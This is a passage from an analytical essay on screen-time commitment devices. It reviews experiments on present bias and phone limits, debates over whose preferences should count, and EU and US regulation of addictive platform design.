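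Few trials can show what people did with the time they saved. People with limits in Phone Dashboard moved about half of that time to other apps on the same phone. The Danish and one sec trials recorded only selected apps, so a similar shift would have made their results look better than they were. Castelo and colleagues provide the best evidence that people used the time for something they valued more, but the tool they tested was the one participants found hardest to keep using.

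Phone time may be the wrong outcome to measure, even when it truly falls. Ahmed and colleagues asked 21 people about 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as the session's length did. Once the researchers accounted for this gap, the apparent effect of length fell by half. The Danish planning group entered an intended time before every session, so a similar trial could measure broken plans directly, provided that teenagers did not just accept the one-minute default.

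### Present bias, habit or inconvenience

A tool can reduce use for at least three reasons. It may help people keep to an earlier plan despite present bias. It may interrupt a habit, giving someone who tapped an icon without thinking a moment to decide. Or it may simply make the phone annoying to use, which would reduce use even among people who were using their phones as they wished.

| Result | Present bias | Interrupted habit | Inconvenience |
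|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer but longer sessions after a six-second wait | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| People turn back once the wait is over | Does not fit, unless temptation lasts seconds | Fits | Does not fit |
| People keep unpaid limits that bind them from tomorrow | Fits, if they foresee the bias | Fits, if they know about the habit | Does not fit |
| An imposed blocker raises earnings but an optional one does not | Fits, if they are naive | Fits, if they overlook the habit | Fits |

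The large reduction from a six-second wait is the least informative of these results because it has several possible explanations. Anyone who has to wait before each visit has a reason to visit less often and stay longer, just as a delivery charge leads people to place fewer, larger orders. A habit of checking the phone would produce the same pattern if the wait eliminated the shortest, emptiest visits first. With present bias, too, a small nuisance is enough to stop a session that barely seemed worthwhile.

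People's choices after the wait are more revealing. Users of one sec turned back about a third of the time even after the six seconds were over and the app was one tap away. Many of them had probably not decided to open the app in the first place, since someone who thought it worth opening six seconds earlier should still open it. Fading temptation is a less likely explanation, because six seconds is far shorter than any of Bao's estimates of how long temptation lasts.

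Stronger evidence for present bias comes from people who accept limits in advance, as participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment did. They would have no reason to accept a limit that was merely inconvenient. But a person who knows that they open Instagram without thinking could want the same limit, so the result shows that people foresee a conflict between their plans and their later behavior, not that delay causes it.

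Comparing the override groups could help explain the reduction. If most of it appears even when people can extend a limit immediately, interrupted habit is the more likely cause. If the reduction grows as the delay rises from 2 minutes to 20, temptation probably lasts for several minutes, but the longer wait could also reduce use by being more of a nuisance. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask people in advance which delay they want for the following week. People who find the wait only a nuisance would choose no delay, while those who expect to be tempted, and know the temptation will pass, would choose a delay long enough to outlast it.

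## Who takes up commitment devices, who needs them and who gives them up

Most people in these trials got their tool from a researcher. Outside experiments, few people pay to restrict themselves, which is surprising if present bias is common. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) considers this a problem for the theory and tries to explain the low demand.

### Why few people pay to bind themselves

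When researchers offer people a commitment device, often only a minority accept it. Laibson's 2018 lecture reports that 28% of clients at a bank in the Philippines accepted an account that locked up their savings, and only 11% of smokers agreed to deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test. It also describes an experiment on tedious work in which 48 of 80 people committed themselves when it was free, but were generally unwilling to pay. Schools, employers and mortgage lenders bind people with deadlines and compulsory repayments, but they rarely advertise this. Web blockers are among the few products Laibson could name that people use purely to restrain themselves.

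Slightly overestimating one's own self-control can be enough to remove demand for a commitment device. In the late-night example (pleasure 10, later harm 15), users foresee giving in only if they believe their β is below two thirds. Someone with a true β of 0.6 who believes it is 0.7 therefore sees no need for a blocker. Cerrone and colleagues' experiment on work found a gap of about this size between actual and believed β, although it was not statistically significant.

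The same user would still want help with milder sessions, because they expect to break their plan when the later harm is between 10 and 14.3. They will actually break it whenever the harm is between 10 and 16.7, so they fail to foresee their most harmful sessions, those with harm between 14.3 and 16.7.

Laibson's model adds uncertainty and price, and it uses a chore instead of a temptation. A person has to do a task once. The effort costs $20 on average but varies from day to day, and each day of delay costs a fixed amount. The person can leave the timing open or commit in advance to doing the task on the first day.

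Suppose the effort can cost anything from $0 to $40 and each day of delay costs $5. Someone without present bias would wait for a day when the effort costs $20 or less, and would pay $15 on average, including the cost of delay. Someone with a β of 0.7 would wait for a day when it costs less than about $14.70, and would pay about $16. Binding themselves to the first day would cost $20 on average, because that day might be a busy one, so even a fully sophisticated person would rather procrastinate.

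A deadline becomes more attractive when delay does more harm. With the same range of effort costs and a true β of 0.7, Laibson's formulas give these results.

| Believed β | Daily cost of delay at which a free deadline seems worthwhile | Largest gain the person expects from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | $10.77 to $37.14 | $1.98 |
| 0.85 | $14.78 to $27.06 | $0.46 |
| 1 | None | None |

People would rather stay flexible if delay costs less than this, and they expect to do the task at once anyway if it costs more. Laibson estimates that a commitment contract costs roughly $5, including the effort of setting it up, which is more than anyone in the table would pay.

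The model describes one chore, and its results depend on the numbers used, but the same comparison can be made for phone blockers. Allcott and colleagues put the average loss from excess use at 22 cents a day, or $6.60 a month. If a blocker's price and inconvenience together came to $5 a month, it would barely be worthwhile for the average user, even if it worked perfectly. Laibson expects people to use free or nearly free devices, which fits the high take-up of free limits in the Phone Dashboard experiment. Low sales of commitment devices are therefore weak evidence that people have no self-control problems.

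### Whether demand shows a self-control problem

High demand is hard to interpret too. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Nobody could earn more by accepting the condition, but 49% accepted it. The share was 64% with a target of 8 visits and 32% with a target of 16.

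The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the person came fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% of members accepted these. Carrera and colleagues report in a later version that about half of the people who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Someone might want help to go more often, or conceivably less often, but taking both contracts makes little sense as a self-control strategy.

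Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people misjudge what a commitment device is worth to them, or feel some pressure to say yes when offered one. If nearly everyone would be better off refusing, even random mistakes will make demand look higher than it should, because most of them will be acceptances.

The contracts were also no more popular with the people most aware of their problem. The researchers measured awareness separately by asking members how much they valued a small payment for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they value it at more, they presumably want the incentive to go as well as the money. On average members did want the incentive, but those who wanted it most were no more likely to take a contract.

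Carrera and colleagues estimate that members had an average β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84. Telling them how often they had gone in the past, and that members tend to overestimate their visits, lowered the believed β from 0.86 to 0.78 and made them less interested in the contracts. Their loss of interest may have been sensible, because a more realistic person sees a greater risk of missing the target and losing $80.

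According to the same estimates, people who took the contracts lost between $7.91 and $18.69 on average, depending on the target. The 12-visit contract increased attendance by about 3.5 visits, but many people missed their target and lost the money, while others put off going and then crammed in too many visits at the end.

Demand for screen-time limits looks more meaningful. In the Phone Dashboard experiment, the people who valued their limits most also tended to set tight ones and to want to cut back, a pattern that random answers would not produce. They were also putting a price on limits they had already tried, whereas the gym members were betting $80 on the next four weeks. It is harder to rule out that participants wanted to please the researchers, since people who wanted to seem disciplined could produce the same pattern.

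Counting everyone who sets a limit can still exaggerate demand. In *Hard vs. soft commitments* (Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues, 2024), 724 French lottery customers played a game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon and lost it if the balloon burst. They could cap how much risk they took. More than a third did, but only about half of the caps were below the level at which they had been playing. A three-hour phone limit likewise does nothing for someone who uses their phone for two hours a day. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only limits that would have reduced a person's earlier use.

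### Paying too much or too little

In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) compared what people would pay for a commitment device with what they lost without it. They had 409 Americans transcribe rows of blurred Greek letters for 15 minutes, at 50 cents a row. Before a second round, participants learned that YouTube videos would play in pop-up windows and appear below each row. They could offer up to $1 to have the videos removed. A higher offer made removal more likely but never certain, so the researchers could also observe people who wanted the videos removed but had to work with them.

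About 40% offered to pay for the device, and the average offer was 27 cents. Of the 383 people who faced the videos, 16% clicked on one. Ek and Samahita then compared each person's offer with the earnings the videos seemed to have cost them. By this measure, 19% had overestimated their need for the device and 48% had underestimated it. Offering too little lost people $30.75 in total, nearly five times the $6.42 lost by offering too much.

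These figures depend on an adjustment for practice. Most people did better in the second round even with the videos there, so the researchers subtracted 2.65 rows from everyone's second score. That was the average improvement among the 26 people whose videos had been removed. Without the adjustment, 29% overestimated their need and 16% underestimated it, and the losses were $13.30 from offering too much and $11.31 from offering too little.

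Some adjustment is necessary, but it leaves a second problem. A person's score can also drop because they are tired or unlucky, and this method attributes the whole drop to the videos. Among the 247 people who faced the videos after offering nothing, 121 did worse than the adjustment predicted and 126 did better. Luck alone would produce about the same split, but the method counts all 121 as underestimating their need.

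On average, the videos seem to have done little harm, lowering scores by about 0.2 rows per person after the adjustment. Each round had an even chance of being the one that counted for pay, so this loss was worth about 5.5 cents. The same people had offered an average of 7.5 cents to remove the videos. The ratio of nearly five to one is therefore weak evidence that underestimating one's need is the bigger problem. Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, argue that pure noise in people's offers could not explain why underestimates dominate, but noise in their scores might.

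Earnings also don't measure the strain of resisting temptation. Some people who seemed to offer too much may have been paying to avoid that strain, like the participants in Toussaert's experiment who wanted a story out of reach although they expected to resist it. Ek and Samahita partly allowed for this by asking whether ignoring the videos had been easier or harder than expected. On this broader measure, 17% overestimated their need for commitment and 24% underestimated it. Those who overestimated it had expected the videos to slow them down, but they worked faster than everyone else. They had not expected to be especially tempted to click.

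Whether more people overestimate or underestimate their need for a commitment device probably depends on how tempting the alternative is. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Ek and Samahita, participants could press a button to stop working and use the internet instead, but only four did. Judged by their earnings, 22% of participants overestimated their need for a device and 6% underestimated it.

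### Commitments that are too weak

Some people who need a commitment device choose one too weak to keep them to their plans. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered savings accounts with a fixed schedule of deposits. Of the people offered an account, 27% signed up. They chose their own penalty for falling three deposits behind, and four in five chose the lowest the bank allowed. Bank savings rose by an average of 429 pesos, or about $10, across everyone offered an account, but 55% of the account holders defaulted and paid a penalty of roughly a day's wage.

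John explains this with partial naivety. People want the smallest penalty that will work, because an emergency might force them to pay it. If they underestimate their present bias even slightly, the penalty they choose will be too small. The table applies this to the late-night session. The user has a true β of 0.6 and can promise to pay a sum immediately if they scroll.

| Believed β | Value they expect the session to have that night | Penalty they choose | What happens |
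|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1 | Just over 1 | They go to bed |
| 0.65 | +0.25 | Just over 0.25 | They scroll and pay |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | None | They scroll |

The session is really worth +1 to all three users when the time comes. Only the user in the middle row would have been better off without the offer, although they understand themselves better than the user in the bottom row. The middle user could protect themselves by choosing a penalty well above the one they think they need.

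Bad luck, such as illness or lost income, does not explain the defaults well. It would have spread them over the months of the plan, but 35 of the 63 people who defaulted never made another deposit after opening the account. Emergencies would also have had to be far more common than the rate of about 3% a week that people reported.

John also found that present-biased people who said they felt strongly tempted were less likely to open an account, and chose higher penalties if they did. This fits the theory, but the penalty result comes from only 109 account holders, and John measured present bias with choices about money.

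Failure is common in the other studies that John reviews. 66% of smokers who staked their savings on a nicotine test failed it, and 80% of people in a study of commercial weight-loss bets lost their bets. The data-entry workers in India met their targets 97% of the time. They had set cautious targets, and missing one was expensive. However, missing a target doesn't always mean the person was worse off. Someone who smokes less for several months before failing the test may still be glad they tried.

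### How users weaken their own settings

A phone user can ignore, loosen or delete a tool that is too weak. *Not Now, Ask Later* examined how this happened among users of HabitLab, a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on certain sites. Its interventions range from easy ones, such as a timer on the page, to hard ones, such as a countdown that closes the tab. The median Facebook visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one and 135 with a hard one.

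Most users of the browser extension HabitLab chose some kind of intervention when they installed it, usually an easy one. The extension then occasionally prompted them, as they arrived at a site, to choose how difficult an intervention they wanted for that visit, if any. Among the 1,240 people who answered this prompt at least 200 times, 73% were choosing no intervention by the 200th answer.

In a later study, 644 users could also decide when HabitLab should ask again: on the next visit, or after an hour, a day or a week. Users most often chose to have no intervention now and to be asked again on the next visit. Those who had lost interest in cutting back should have chosen to wait a week to avoid the question. If users' wishes really changed from visit to visit, they should often have chosen something stricter the next time, but those who had settled into choosing no intervention seldom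 went back. Even when the researchers simulated asking at most once a week, they could predict a user's choice correctly 93% of the time by assuming it would match the last one.

Partial naivety predicts this behavior. The user in the table who believes their β is 0.65 expects the session to be worth +0.25, so they install a tool that makes scrolling less pleasant and reduces its value by 0.5. But when the session arrives, it is worth +1, or +0.5 with the tool running, so they would scroll anyway and may as well turn the tool off. They still expect the next session to be worth only +0.25, so they keep the tool installed to use again. A fully naive user would never have installed it, and a fully sophisticated one would have known it was too weak.

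Experience seems to correct such a forecast only slowly. Among 349 people who told HabitLab at least ten times when to ask again, the share who chose their next visit stayed roughly stable.

The researchers give several other possible reasons for the decline. Some people may have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline and cared less once it had passed. Others may have found the interventions more distracting than helpful, or liked the question itself as a reminder. Choosing to be asked again later may also let people feel that they haven't given up. The 1,240 long-term users are a selected group that leaves out both people who uninstalled HabitLab early and people for whom it worked so well that they rarely visited the sites.

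Most users eventually left. An experiment on how often to ask the question recorded 1,029 departures among 1,108 users over 528 days. People who saw the question on a quarter of their visits left at a rate 22% lower than those who saw it every time, and many former users complained that it appeared too often. Some users therefore left out of irritation with the software rather than weak resolve, and others may have left because they no longer needed help.

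Few people permanently switched off their limits in the Phone Dashboard experiment, perhaps partly because changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Loosening a limit therefore didn't help someone who wanted to scroll that night. HabitLab, by contrast, asked people what they wanted as they opened Facebook, when they were most tempted.

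## Whose preference should count, and who may set the limits

HabitLab's users wanted to spend less time on sites such as Facebook when they installed the extension, but their preference changed when they opened Facebook. This conflict doesn't show which preference was mistaken. Anyone defending binding tools needs a reason to favor the earlier one, and a stronger reason when someone other than the user sets the limit.

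### Reasons to side with the plan

O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run view excludes β, so the session in the late-night example (pleasure 10, later harm 15, β 0.6) has a value of −5. β is excluded because the user gives a moment extra weight only while it is the present. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the user agrees that Thursday's session is a bad idea. They change their mind only on Thursday night, and even then they would reject the same session for Friday.

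A different argument starts from what people endorse on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to scroll, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. His standard example is an addict who takes a drug while wishing not to want it. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses this distinction to define one part of authenticity as acting on desires that one endorses.

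This argument supports a plan only if the person endorses it. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. Her preferences never reverse, since she goes to work every day as planned, yet she is not living by the desires she endorses. Similarly, someone may plan to be off the phone by nine only because a parent or a boss has made them feel guilty about using it.

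Judging sessions by whether the user regrets them the next morning would reject too many. This test seems simpler because the user knows by then how the evening went, but they are still tired after the pleasure has ended. Suppose a session brings pleasure worth 10 and harm worth 8, so the user chooses it both in advance and at the time. If past pleasure counts for only half in the morning, the user compares 5 with 8 and regrets a session that was worth having. The absence of regret is still fairly good evidence that a session did no great harm.

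### Reasons to doubt the planner

In the economist Robert Sugden's view, someone who plans to scroll less and then breaks the plan can accept both acts as their own. He denies that the planner is the true self. People change their minds for many reasons, and Sugden thinks economists should care about what people have the opportunity to do, whether or not their choices are consistent.

Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo argue that an inconsistency shows only that two preferences conflict. The late-night user could become consistent either by being patient at eleven or by being impatient all the time. If they valued each day at 0.6 times the day before, they would value the session a day ahead at 0.6 × (10 − 0.6 × 15), or +0.6, so they would plan to scroll and then do it. Preferring the patient version requires a value judgment that the β–δ model does not supply.

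Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid that judgment. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. In the late-night example, if a session's later harm is between 10 and about 16.7, the user's choice depends on when they make it. The method therefore does not rank scrolling against sleep for these sessions, which are the ones commitment devices are meant to prevent.

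The method can still rank some changes to the app. If the same pleasure came with a harm of 12 instead of 15, the session's value would rise from +1 to +2.8 in the moment and from −3 to −1.2 the day before. The user would prefer the less harmful app at both times, so a designer could improve it without deciding which of the user's preferences should count.

A user may also lack relevant information when making a plan. On Monday, they don't know who will be online on Thursday or how good the film will be. The table compares an ordinary late session with three harder cases.

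| Case | Earlier plan | Wish at the time | Next morning | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary late session | Sleep | Scroll | Regrets it | Rejects it |
| Strict planner's lock shuts out a friend in trouble | Block all messages | Answer | Regrets the lock | Would have answered |
| Unplanned evening online with a sister | Read a book | Stay online | No regret | Approves |
| Nightly celebrity gossip | Scroll | Scroll | No regret | Wishes they didn't want it |

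The strict planner's case shows that the long-run view can differ from the earlier plan. The long-run view removes the extra weight on the present but includes what the person has learned since noon. If answering the friend is worth 40 and the harm from lost sleep is 15, the long-run value of answering is +25, and the lock was a mistake.

The unplanned evening works the same way. If it brings pleasure worth 20 and harm worth 15, it is worth +5 on the long-run view, and the user was right to drop the book. But this user would also have stayed up for a session that brought pleasure worth only 10, which they should have skipped. Anyone who sees only that they stayed up can't tell the two evenings apart. The user may not be able to either, since people are good at finding reasons to treat tonight as special.

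It is best to treat a person's earlier plan as evidence of what they want. The evidence is strong when they have made the same plan many times, know what they usually miss in the evening by following it, and still keep the limit after trying it. Many people in the Phone Dashboard experiment met this standard, because they gave up money to keep limits they had already tried. A lock that someone sets once, after a bad night, should carry less weight.

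### Feeds and the desires people do not endorse

Brown argues that recommenders pull people away from the desires they endorse because they learn mainly from behavior. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula in which a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted share ten times as much. Expected viewing time adds to the score, while signs of clickbait, fake accounts or low-quality news reduce it. The formula has no term for whether the user wants to be someone who watches such things.

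A user who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or been talking to their spouse. Brown points out that a recommender relying on behavior alone can't tell these cases apart. The economist Amartya Sen made the same objection in the 1970s to inferring people's preferences from their choices.

Unlike an argument based on discounting, this one does not depend on delay. The person in the last row of the table plans to read gossip, reads it and has no regrets. Their β could be 1, and they have no self-control problem in the sense used so far. On Brown's account they still have a problem, because they act on a desire they would rather not have. The reverse can also happen, when someone breaks a plan to sleep for a conversation they fully endorse.

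Brown cites the Phone Dashboard results as evidence of the problem and compares people who overuse social media with Frankfurt's addict. That is reasonable for participants who set limits because they wanted to change. But the experiment measured how far people exceeded the amount of use they would have chosen in advance, and some of them may have planned their use to satisfy somebody else, as the lawyer did.

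The remedies differ as well. A lock would shorten the gossip session without changing the feed. Brown proposes that platforms survey users about what they want to see, let them plug in filters made by outside organisations, or give them a recommender they can talk to. Many people ignore the controls they already have, but Brown replies that this finding covers only simple controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of one kind.

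Even Brown does not think stated wishes should always take priority. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If her feed had been limited to what she had asked for, she might never have considered that she might be bisexual. Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of conservative religious content and wrongly infers that she behaves like a conservative. The recommender is basing its choices on her neighborhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices, so that people can learn from them without being misled. The desires a person endorses depend partly on what they have come across, which is another reason not to treat an early plan as final.

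### When someone else sets the limit

People who set their own limits have at least chosen the planner's preference themselves. A company or government that sets limits has to choose for people who differ widely. Allcott and colleagues report that in the Phone Dashboard experiment, self-control problems added very little to some participants' phone use but more than an hour a day for 32% of them.

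| Limit | People with little overuse | Naive heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Tool the user chooses | Can ignore it | Rarely look for it |
| Default the user can switch off | Have to switch it off | Get it without asking |
| Rule against a design feature | Lose a feature they may like | Get some protection |
| Ban on the platform | Lose all its benefits | Get full protection, unless they evade it |

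Suppose a limit saves each of the heaviest 32% of users 30 cents a day, an average of 9.6 cents across all users. If the other users can switch it off, and the annoyance costs each of them 2 cents a day, the average cost across all users is about 1.4 cents. If they can't, and the limit costs each of them 20 cents a day, the average cost is 13.6 cents and the limit does more harm than good. Even if half of the heavy users also switched off the adjustable limit, at the same 2-cent cost, it would still do more good than harm. The amounts are invented, but they show why wide variation among users favours limits that people can adjust.

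Allcott and colleagues suggest that regulators could require default limits, or regular prompts to set them. Built-in tools are hard to find and few people use them, but most participants in the experiment set limits once the researchers guided them through the process. The argument for a default is strongest for fully naive users, who never look for a blocker. They would also keep a limit that starts at a quarter past eleven, as in Bao's simulations, because they expect to have stopped by then.

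At a quarter past eleven, though, the naive user wants to carry on, and will switch the default limit off if that is quick and easy. To help such users much, a default therefore needs a delay before they can switch it off, as does a limit that users set themselves. But users would also have to wait on a night when a friend needs them.

Critics object that a default takes advantage of users' inertia, much as autoplay does. Defenders usually reply that some default is unavoidable. An app that plays the next video automatically already has one, and the company that chose it earns money from viewing time. That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a regulator would choose better. Sugden's objection is also stronger against a default than against a tool the user picked, because someone who likes their unplanned evenings never agreed to let a planner overrule them.

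Regulators can also be wrong. Many participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment were content with how much they used their phones, and a limit based on the average would interrupt some of them for no benefit. Whitman and Rizzo stress how much an outsider would need to know, including what people already do to restrain themselves. A person who charges their phone in the kitchen may not need a second barrier. The fact that people keep a default also doesn't show that it helps them. Gym members accepted contracts that lost them money, and some phone users will leave a limit on because they never noticed it.

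The European Union is debating how strong its rules should be. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that two recent proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative text of EU legislation. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on November 11, would require companies to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. It is still a proposal, and Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to take positions the next day, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

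The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it rejected the idea partly because this would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where people face so many settings and choices that they blame the law for the nuisance. Among people who answered the Commission's consultation and supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted users to opt in to these features, but these respondents were not a random sample.

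On this theory, an off switch mainly helps people who know they have a problem. Turning features such as autoplay off by default would also help naive users, but only until the app offered to turn them on at eleven at night, when they would be tempted to accept. It would make more sense to ask people in the morning and apply their answer from the next day.

Advance choices are harder to rely on with children. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled long-run preferences about social media, so they may have no reliable plan to protect. New York bars platforms from showing under-18s algorithmically chosen feeds without a parent's consent, and Australia passed a ban on social media for under-16s in 2024. Allcott and colleagues think it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use.

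Social pressure is a separate reason for collective rules, and it does not depend on anyone's self-control. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents voluntarily pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

### Addictive or merely engaging

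Autoplay and better videos can both keep people watching longer. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time on the app in future. The definition is clear, but it assumes that advance choice is the right standard, which is disputed. The same feature can be addictive for one user and engaging for another.

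#### K.G.M. v. Meta

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

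A negligence case depends on whether a company was careless and whether its carelessness contributed to an injury. The jury did not have to decide whether most users would choose in advance to do without infinite scroll. A feature could injure someone even if people are happy to have it, or waste an hour of everyone's evening without injuring anyone. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about how common self-control problems are, though it gives companies a reason to look for harm. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

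#### The findings on TikTok

On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system, and says that constant new content puts users into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggests phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender system.

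*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission added preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on harmful "rabbit holes" in November. None of these findings is final, and the Commission could still accept binding commitments from TikTok or fine its parent company up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

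The Commission looks for compulsive use in behavior, and faults TikTok for ignoring how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. These are sensible warning signs, but a teenager messaging a cousin in another time zone would show both. The Commission also complains that users can dismiss TikTok's time-management tools too easily. Here it takes the planner's side, because someone who thought the later wish should count would want the tools to be easy to dismiss.

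#### Where to draw the line

*Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by Spain's data protection and competition authorities (AEPD and CNMC), defines addictive design as design intended to make people use a service for longer, more often or more intensively than they otherwise might choose. The implied comparison is with a less persuasive app. The authorities are concerned when engagement is the company's objective, and not when a service is merely engaging. But a company can pursue engagement by finding videos that people are glad to have watched, so its intentions are a poor guide to how the service affected its users.

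Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026) proposes a test closer to the idea of a broken plan. It would require evidence that a platform captures people's attention excessively and that this harms their autonomy, mental health or social life. Staying longer than intended and finding it hard to stop would count as a loss of autonomy, so the test would not require a diagnosis of addiction.

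Platforms could test whether a feature is addictive or merely engaging by asking a random group of users today which features they want switched on tomorrow. If many people who use autoplay every night turn it off for the next day, it is addictive for them in the sense Allcott and colleagues use. If they leave it on, it may be merely engaging, but fully naive users would also leave it on because they expect to stop after one video.
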